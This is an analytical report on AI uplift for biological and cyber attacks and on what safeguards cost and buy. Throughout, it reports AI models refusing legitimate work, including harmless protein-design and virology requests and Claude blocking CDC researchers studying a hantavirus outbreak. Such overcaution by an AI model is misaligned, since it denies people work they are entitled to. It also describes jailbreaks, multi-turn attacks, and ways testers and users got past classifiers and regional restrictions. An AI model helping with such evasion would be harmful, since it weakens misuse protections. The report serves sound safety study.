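By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise could not. One of its researchers helped the research group Active Site test this.

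The resulting trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is the largest so far of AI assistance with physical biology. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, half had a background in biology, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Using a harmless virus, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before passing them to the scorers.

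The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

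The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that at the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. A pooled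 estimate chosen after the main result deserves less weight than a planned one, but Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes the trend as positive.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users thought less of the models in the eighth week than in the second. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

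One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by going through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

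Wrong advice from the models accounts for part of the difference. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had used a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much less well.

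### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models from 2025 raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

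Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The two ratios are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes more common, so an analyst who entered 4.16 as a ratio of probabilities would overstate the effect by about a fifth.

On a test of practical virology, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts without AI, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22%. The novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert comparison. However, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes rejecting good answers or asking for help badly.

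The design was less rigorous than the laboratory trial's. Only 57 people took part. Ten, with no science background, did most of the written problems and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the programming problems, and the researchers assigned them to a group at random. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses add uncertainty, but they are unlikely to explain all of a threefold overall difference, especially since the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets.

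On the remaining set, a long virology problem, the AI group scored slightly lower (53% versus 58%). The researchers had given everyone the published paper the problem was based on. They suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right source, and with it most of the advantage of having AI. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence either way.

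Unlike the laboratory participants, these novices used models with their ordinary safeguards on, so the result already includes the effect of any refusals. Nine in ten gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

### Planning a weapon

Anthropic has measured uplift on a task closer to an attack, in which participants write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon and experts grade it. In its 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, novices with access to the model wrote notably better plans than novices with only the internet. The Opus 4 result was one reason Anthropic released that model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials had only about eight to ten participants, so one or two unusually able people could change the result.

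Anthropic later recruited biologists with doctorates. Its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had 33 participants. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

A plan that scores 0.64 does not have a 64% chance of working, and a single fatal mistake can make a high-scoring plan useless. An estimate of expected loss therefore cannot use the ratio of the two scores, about 1.7, in place of a ratio of success rates.

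### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in how much they depend on knowledge. AI can fully answer a written question, but it can only describe how to keep cells alive. The proxy task also determines which obstacles the trial leaves out. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and Zhang and colleagues the key paper for one problem. If AI would help most with a step the researchers completed for everyone, the trial will understate uplift. If the trial omits the hardest step and AI can't help with it, a good result on the other steps may mean little.

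Participants' experience can raise or lower uplift. Experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, but they have less to learn. Nobody seems to have published a trial of AI assistance for experienced biologists in a physical laboratory, so laboratory evidence is missing for the people best able to carry out an attack.

How much AI access helps also depends on the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had nothing to do with weapons, and speed at programming may not carry over to biology, but the result is evidence that one model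 can be considerably more useful than another recent model.

METR's design also suits break-even analysis better than a comparison with the internet alone, because if Fable 5 refuses to help someone, they can usually use an older or less guarded model instead.

The laboratory trial does not justify setting today's uplift to zero. It could easily have missed a real effect in 2025, and the models have since improved at parts of the work where they gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is still good evidence that the 2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices, such as a tenfold increase in success. No comparable laboratory trial has yet tested the models of late 2026.

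### Attacks on a simulated company

Researchers can test cyberattacks more directly because an AI model can carry out the whole attack itself. They build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the institute's hardest range yet. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders included strong security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

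The run counts in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The times and costs come from AISI's report, as cited in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). All three models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
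| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row do not prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Even so, this is a very large change since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network. AISI reports that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

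The gap between OpenAI's models was smaller in tests by the security company Irregular, some of which used real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges (a factor of 4.5), and from 17% to 39% on hard ones (a factor of 2.3). Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category. These increases are probably a better guide to a varied set of targets than the result from a single range, which is all-or-nothing if one obstacle stops the weaker model every time.

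### What the safeguards hold back

AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. They measure the ability an attacker could use if the safeguards failed completely. How often the safeguards fail has to be measured separately.

The tests do not give an uplift ratio because they had no control group of human attackers and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's results can serve as a rough baseline instead. If an attacker blocked from using GPT-6.2 Astra can get nothing better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a perfect safeguard would reduce their chance of success on this range from nearly certain to very low. This benefit lasts only until an equally capable model without safeguards is available.

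In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind leading models in cybersecurity, and it later found a smaller gap. It cautions that these findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances as quickly.

Real attacks would also differ from the test. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff or AI system responding to alarms. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and Zorz reports that an error in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. These conditions made the attack easier, but better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could make real attacks more successful.

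At these prices, defenders need to do more than stop most attacks. Suppose a security team caught 95% of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. If the attempts were independent and getting caught had no consequences, an attacker would spend an average of $3,360 on computing for each success. That cost alone would deter few criminals, but the team might deter more if each failure gave investigators evidence or led to the attacker losing their account.

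Companies can improve their defences whether or not AI developers restrict their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If organisations improve their defences, the baseline loss will fall.

### From a ratio to a baseline loss

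An uplift ratio enters the break-even calculation through the loss that the same attackers would cause without AI. Call this loss L₀ and the ratio u. If AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the damage from each success, the baseline loss is

L = u × L₀

AI adds (u − 1) × L₀ of this. A safeguard that stopped every AI-assisted attempt would still leave L₀, so if u is above 1, the risk reduction cannot exceed

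1 − 1/u

At a ratio of 1.42, the limit is 30%, even for a classifier that never misses. Blocked attackers who return to the internet succeed 1/u times as often as they would have with AI, so displacement is at least 0.70 at this ratio. Access to other AI models raises displacement further.

Suppose that a group of novices would cause $100 million in losses a year without AI, and that all of them would use the guarded model if they could. A classifier that costs $20 million a year stops 80% of their attempts, and the novices it blocks can use only the internet. The table shows what the classifier would save at several ratios from the trials.

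| Ratio | Where it comes from | Baseline loss | Loss added by AI | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Laboratory trial, low end of pooled estimate | $74 million | None | None |
| 1.42 | Laboratory trial, pooled estimate | $142 million | $42 million | $34 million |
| 2.62 | Laboratory trial, high end of pooled estimate | $262 million | $162 million | $130 million |
| 3.4 | Computer-based trial | $340 million | $240 million | $192 million |

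The classifier breaks even at a ratio of 1.25, which is well inside the interval from the laboratory trial. The trial therefore cannot show whether the classifier is worth its cost, although the central estimate suggests that it is.

The break-even ratio is very sensitive to L₀. If the novices would cause only $10 million in losses without AI, the break-even ratio would be 3.5. For attackers who have no chance without AI, L₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined. An analyst then has to use the difference between the two success rates. Estimating a very small difference takes far more participants than any trial has had.

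### Links that the trials leave out

No trial measures whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack. Participants attempt the task because someone pays them to, so the number of attempts is the same with and without AI. Outside a trial, some people might attempt an attack only because AI made it look feasible. If AI doubled the number of attempts and multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, the expected loss would be 2.84 times as large.

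Obtaining materials is another gap. If only one attacker in ten can get what they need, with or without AI, L₀ falls to a tenth of its value, but the ratio stays the same because both groups face the same obstacle. The ratio changes only if AI also helps attackers obtain materials.

An analyst also cannot multiply the ratio for a single task by itself to get the ratio for a whole attack. If three tasks were independent and each had a ratio of 1.42, the ratio for completing all three would be 2.9. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' model gave only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without help. The participants also did not have to combine the tasks into a single project, which an attacker would have to do.

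AI access could help an attacker less or more if they have longer than the trial allowed. The AI users who grew cells six days sooner had an advantage in an eight-week trial, but those six days might matter little to someone willing to spend a year. For harder tasks, eight weeks may have been too short for an advantage to appear.

The size of the attack matters most if losses are fat-tailed. A trial counts each success equally, but a biological attack could kill anywhere from a few people to millions. A trial in which participants make a small amount of a harmless virus doesn't measure whether AI would help someone cause a larger outbreak. If AI did help with that, the expected loss could rise steeply even with a success ratio of 1, where AI makes success no more likely.

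The same ratio can represent different amounts of harm depending on who the attackers are. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and ten experts each have a 20% chance. A ratio of 1.42 adds about 0.4 successful attacks among the novices and 0.8 among the experts. The experts' attacks would probably also be larger.

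## Laboratory tests: protection, false refusals and running cost

The laboratory biology trial and the cyber-range tests measured what people and models could do with safeguards switched off. Researchers have also tested the safeguards themselves, and the results help estimate three quantities in the break-even condition: the share of attempts that a safeguard stops (b), the false refusal rate (f) and the computing cost of checking each request (c). A figure for b means little without the other two, because a model that refused every request would stop every attack.

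### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's researchers have published figures for protection, false refusals and running cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of permitted and restricted subjects, which they called a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying controlled chemicals. The team used a language model to generate example requests and answers for each subject, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and cuts it off if the text appears harmful.

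The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the team made it very strict. Testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. None succeeded, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. Automated attacks, including kinds absent from the training data, succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A version for all four kinds of weapon wrongly refused about 1.74% of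 traffic, more than four times the increase from the chemical-only version.

These figures describe one choice of classifier thresholds. Sharma and colleagues capped the false refusal rate on test data, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within that cap. With a looser cap, the classifiers would have blocked more attacks but also refused more harmless requests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in this design and replaced it. Their new classifier assesses each answer together with the request, which makes disguised content easier to recognise but costs 50% more to run. They therefore added a cheap first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the guarded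 model's internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already done most of the computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

The table compares the four tested systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Testers' attempts | Real requests refused |
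|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| New classifier on all traffic | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe (final) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is the most certain of these results. If the previous system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1%. The improvement in protection is less certain because the final system's score is based on only one vulnerability. At the previous system's rate, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

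Measurements by Cunningham and colleagues imply that false refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests under the previous system to 0.05%. The researchers contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this makes the improvement look larger than it is. The 2025 figure is a percentage of conversations, each of which can contain many requests.

The earlier break-even example shows roughly what these changes are worth. Its hypothetical deployment receives 10 billion requests a year, with a fixed cost of $5 million, a baseline loss of $200 million and a loss of $2 per false refusal. If the developer spends one cent on answering an average request, the previous system costs about $43 million a year and the final one about $16 million, so the critical risk reduction falls from 22% to 8%. Lower computing costs account for more than four-fifths of the saving.

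False refusals fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects. If virology made up one request in a thousand and received all the false refusals, an average rate of 0.05% would mean refusing half of all virology requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false refusals on chemistry questions. The number of refusals also depends on the developer's policy. Anthropic had these classifiers by January 2026, but in June it still chose to block almost all biology questions on Fable 5.

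The tests also understate what the best attackers can do. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. But a jailbreak may not restore all of the model's usefulness. Two successful techniques cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Counting every successful jailbreak as full access therefore overstates the remaining risk, at least until attackers find techniques that degrade the answers less.

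### Harmless requests that look harmful

Refusal training alone did little against the testers in 2025. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' requests on several versions of the model. The version without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 16% of them, and the version with refusal training did so for 14%. Adding both classifiers to refusal training reduced this to 0.5%. The first figure is low, probably because testers had altered their questions to get past the safeguards, which also made the answers less useful. Refusal training should work better against people who ask directly, but it can also make a model refuse harmless questions.

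Researchers measure false refusals with over-refusal benchmarks, sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with danger may refuse it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes how these benchmarks have grown. XSTest, the first, contained 250 safe requests written by hand. OR-Bench later assembled 80,000, and found that across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

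A model's refusal rate on such a benchmark is usually much higher than its false refusal rate in normal use, because researchers choose requests close to the boundary. If a model refuses 20% of the benchmark, but only one ordinary request in 1,000 resembles the benchmark, those refusals add 0.02 percentage points to f. A developer can make this conversion by checking its own traffic, but outsiders don't know the mix of requests.

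*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the main benchmarks test each request separately, so they can miss cases in which rephrasing a harmless question, without changing its meaning, turns an answer into a refusal. Such a refusal delays a user by a few seconds if the second try works, but an automated research program that stops at the first refusal may lose the whole job.

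### Better judgment or stricter settings

Plotting harmful answers against false refusals at different levels of strictness gives a trade-off curve. A stricter setting only moves a model along the curve. If the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the whole curve shifts, and the developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

Weidener and colleagues found what looks like a case of stricter settings. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, aimed at a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or other tightly controlled target. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless versions, and Claude Opus 4.7, two releases later, refused 77%. Both models refused every task in the riskiest group, and every time they also refused all 15 plainly harmful requests in a separate set. Because Opus 4.5 already refused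 all the most dangerous requests, the test could not have detected any improvement in resistance to jailbreaks, which might have justified some of the extra refusals.

xAI's Grok 4.20 was much better at distinguishing harmless tasks from risky ones. It refused 3% of the harmless tasks and 82% of the riskiest. But even the riskiest tasks had a legitimate research purpose, so some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

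Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (*BioTIER*, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that they thought a model should refuse from the general public and 144 that they thought it should answer. Claude models were the strictest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of the dangerous requests but answered only 76% of the harmless ones. Most of its false refusals were on borderline subjects, such as basic facts about dangerous germs. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused fewer than 6% of the dangerous requests and almost none of the harmless ones.

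Some of the results suggest a better trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95% of the dangerous requests, about as many as Opus 4.7, but answered at least 86% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.7 answered 79%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more, refusing 46% of the dangerous requests in May 2026 and 74% in July, while its score on harmless requests moved by no more than about two percentage points. All of its refusals came from the model itself in May, but nearly all came from a filter outside the model by July, so the improvement probably reflects a new or stricter classifier and is little evidence about refusal training.

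Test results can also go out of date quickly. Over the same few weeks, the share of dangerous requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67% to 52%, and the share that Grok 4.20 refused fell from 80% to 68%. An analyst who used the May figures in July would have overestimated b for both.

Older comparisons of general-purpose safety training give a mixed picture. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than Claude 3. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the rates of false refusal and harmful answers (r = −0.03). Some of their results on the OR-Bench requests were:

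| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata did worse than Qwen on both measures, so poor protection and frequent false refusals can occur together. Better training could therefore improve both, but making a given model stricter may still increase false refusals. The second column is less reliable than the first, because the two AI models that graded the answers often disagreed about what counted as unsafe. Much of the study concerned offensive content, which may be easier to recognise than dangerous biology.

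Safety training examples often pair a harmful request with a stock refusal and a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made models less safe. The experiments did not include models with more than 80 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may not respond the same way.

Different benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused about 95% of Weidener and colleagues' tasks, including nearly all the harmless ones, but fewer than 30% of the dangerous requests in Marshall and colleagues' test. The requests differed, and the companies that provide access to a model may add their own filters. Any single score is therefore a rough guide to b or f. None of these benchmarks covers Fable 5 or the GPT-6 models.

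Marshall and colleagues' results also show that an attacker whom Claude refuses can easily find another model that will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 dangerous requests, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. DeepSeek-V3.1's answer rate suggests 95% displacement, but the true figure could be well below that, because the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct and a weaker model's advice could be wrong at a crucial step.

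### Refusals that follow vocabulary

Many biologists now use AI agents for long tasks involving data files and software tools. A filter that reads only the request can miss a danger in the data. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 routine research tasks taken from published work and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached file. It covered 16 combinations of ten models and supporting software.

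The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task is a request for proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. A company developing an antivenom might need such proteins, but the word "toxin" alone could trigger a filter.

Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other (r = 0.91). Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model examined the data. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. For hazards of this kind, a stricter filter therefore mostly adds false refusals.

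The comparison is deliberately hard on filters, because the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. They acknowledge that a developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks because the work could be misused. The results are good evidence that filters can miss concealed hazards, but they do not show that filters fail against the more obvious requests that most novices would make.

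Letting the model examine the data could improve both rates, though the evidence so far is weak. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether a task was dangerous instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 15% to 20% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%, but filters blocked so many runs that few were left to analyse. Having a large model inspect every file would also cost more than a simple filter, so a developer might use the model only on requests the filter flags.

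### Longer conversations

Real attackers can keep trying after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report published in May by the technology company Cisco, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continued over several turns of conversation, using 15 commercial models.

Attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single prompts and 8% to 88% of the time in longer conversations, depending on the model. The success rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer that tested GPT-5.4 only with single prompts would therefore have greatly underestimated the success rate in longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that all the Claude models stayed between 11% and 16% in longer conversations.

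The ranking of the models also changed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in longer conversations. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its rate from 88% to 43%, but the extra reasoning also takes computing time on harmless requests.

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco had used conversations of up to five turns to get information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* presents this finding alongside success rates of 8% to 88%. Those rates match the ones in the May report, which covered many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. They therefore don't measure how often an attacker would get useful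 help with a biological weapon.

The same article mentions a separate incident in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a hantavirus outbreak. Cisco measured only successful attacks, so its results do not show whether the models with the lowest rates also refused more harmless requests.

The May results probably overstate how easily attackers could misuse the finished products, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies add. They may also understate the danger, because attackers can try repeatedly. At an 11% success rate per attempt, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. The test did not measure how long real attackers would persist or whether account bans would stop them.

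### The cost and yield of red-teaming

The 2025 test of Anthropic's prototype shows roughly what red-teaming costs. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and estimate that 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each successful report and paid out $95,000 in total. That is about $20 an hour for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, because most testers earned little or nothing. The full cost was higher, since Anthropic also had to pay staff to run the programme, grade 113 reports and fix the weaknesses.

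Testers are unlikely to keep working for so little if the chance of a reward becomes very small. At a more typical professional rate of $100 an hour, the same effort would cost $472,000. Finding one high-risk vulnerability in the final system of 2026 took an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or about $174,000 of work at that rate.

An attacker may need less time than the average of 1,736 hours per discovery. The person who made the discovery reported spending 30 hours. Testers differ greatly in skill, and the most dangerous attackers may resemble the best testers more than the average one.

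The testers' hours also give some idea of how the effort needed to defeat the classifiers has changed. In the previous system, testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one in the first version of the new classifier, after 100 hours, and none in the final system. The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small and the testers estimated their own hours.

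Bounties can also misdirect testers' effort. In the 2025 programme, testers earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful attack. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. The classifiers may therefore have resisted these testers better than the scores suggest, and the programme may not have shown how well they would resist people who needed answers that worked.

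### What a discovered weakness is worth

Red-teaming reduces risk only through the repairs that follow, so its value lies in the information it provides. Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision, so red-teaming is worth nothing if the developer would do the same thing whatever the testers found.

The hypothetical classifier that saves $40 million a year can illustrate the calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has a serious weakness that attackers would use to halve its benefit for six months, at a loss of $10 million. Testing costs $200,000 and would reveal the weakness half the time. A repair would cost $1 million, including the extra false refusals. The expected gain from testing is

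0.2 × 0.5 × ($10 million − $1 million) = $900,000

This is $700,000 more than the cost. The overall chance of finding such a weakness at which testing breaks even is a little over 2%, compared with the assumed 10%. If the only available repair would cost users more than $10 million in false refusals, the developer should leave the weakness alone, and finding it would have no value unless it led to some other measure.

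Some repairs inconvenience users much more than others. During the 2025 programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had connected the classifier, which let the model continue for up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Fixing an error like that doesn't inconvenience users, but the repair for the Amazon researchers' technique in June 2026 caused more false refusals in routine coding.

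A repair is also worth less if attackers can soon find another way in. If the next jailbreak takes 30 hours to find, closing the first one delays a skilled attacker by about 30 hours and may stop an impatient novice altogether. Test scores measured just after a repair probably overstate the protection it gives, because attackers have not yet had time to adapt.

Testing that finds no serious weakness can still be valuable if it leads a developer to release a model sooner or relax an overly strict classifier. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic had withstood thousands of hours of testing, which gave its developers some reason to think they could loosen it. They then had to test the looser version, because the earlier result applied only to the strict one.

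After release, a bounty programme can also give a developer early warning that risk is rising. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises Clymer and colleagues' safety case, describes how a developer could use ongoing test results to update its risk estimate. If testers began finding jailbreaks much faster, the developer could strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before many attackers had learned the same techniques.

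## Records from deployed systems: misuse caught and legitimate users blocked

Researchers choose the requests in a laboratory test, but once a model is in public use, its developer can see what real attackers ask for, and legitimate users find out which of their requests it refuses. Developers publish detailed reports on the misuse they catch. There is much less evidence about the legitimate work they block, and it comes mostly from complaints, individual incidents and the developers' own tests.

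### What threat reports count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, weapons software and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so an analyst cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is.

For biology, Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the same work could help treat a disease or cause one. Counting all 35 as misuse would greatly overstate the threat.

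The report includes five biological case studies. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In all five cases, they got around the company's regional restrictions or hid who they were.

| Research | Did Anthropic's classifiers block it? | Help the researchers still got from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Yes | Editing of later research papers |
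| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Yes, on stronger models | Planning and data analysis from weaker models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | No | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Mostly not | A catalogue of toxins and a design program |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly not | Computer-based design and progress reports |

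The classifiers worked on the material they were built to block. Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, while the venom and toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds. An analyst who measured the blocking rate on novices' requests about known weapons and applied it to experts' requests about new compounds would greatly overestimate b, the share of attempts that a safeguard stops.

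The cases provide almost no information about the baseline loss. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude.

Counts are larger in cybersecurity. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random and does not include every ban. About 69% of the users had asked Claude to help develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Many of the bans therefore reached people who were still preparing, some of whom might never have attacked anyone.

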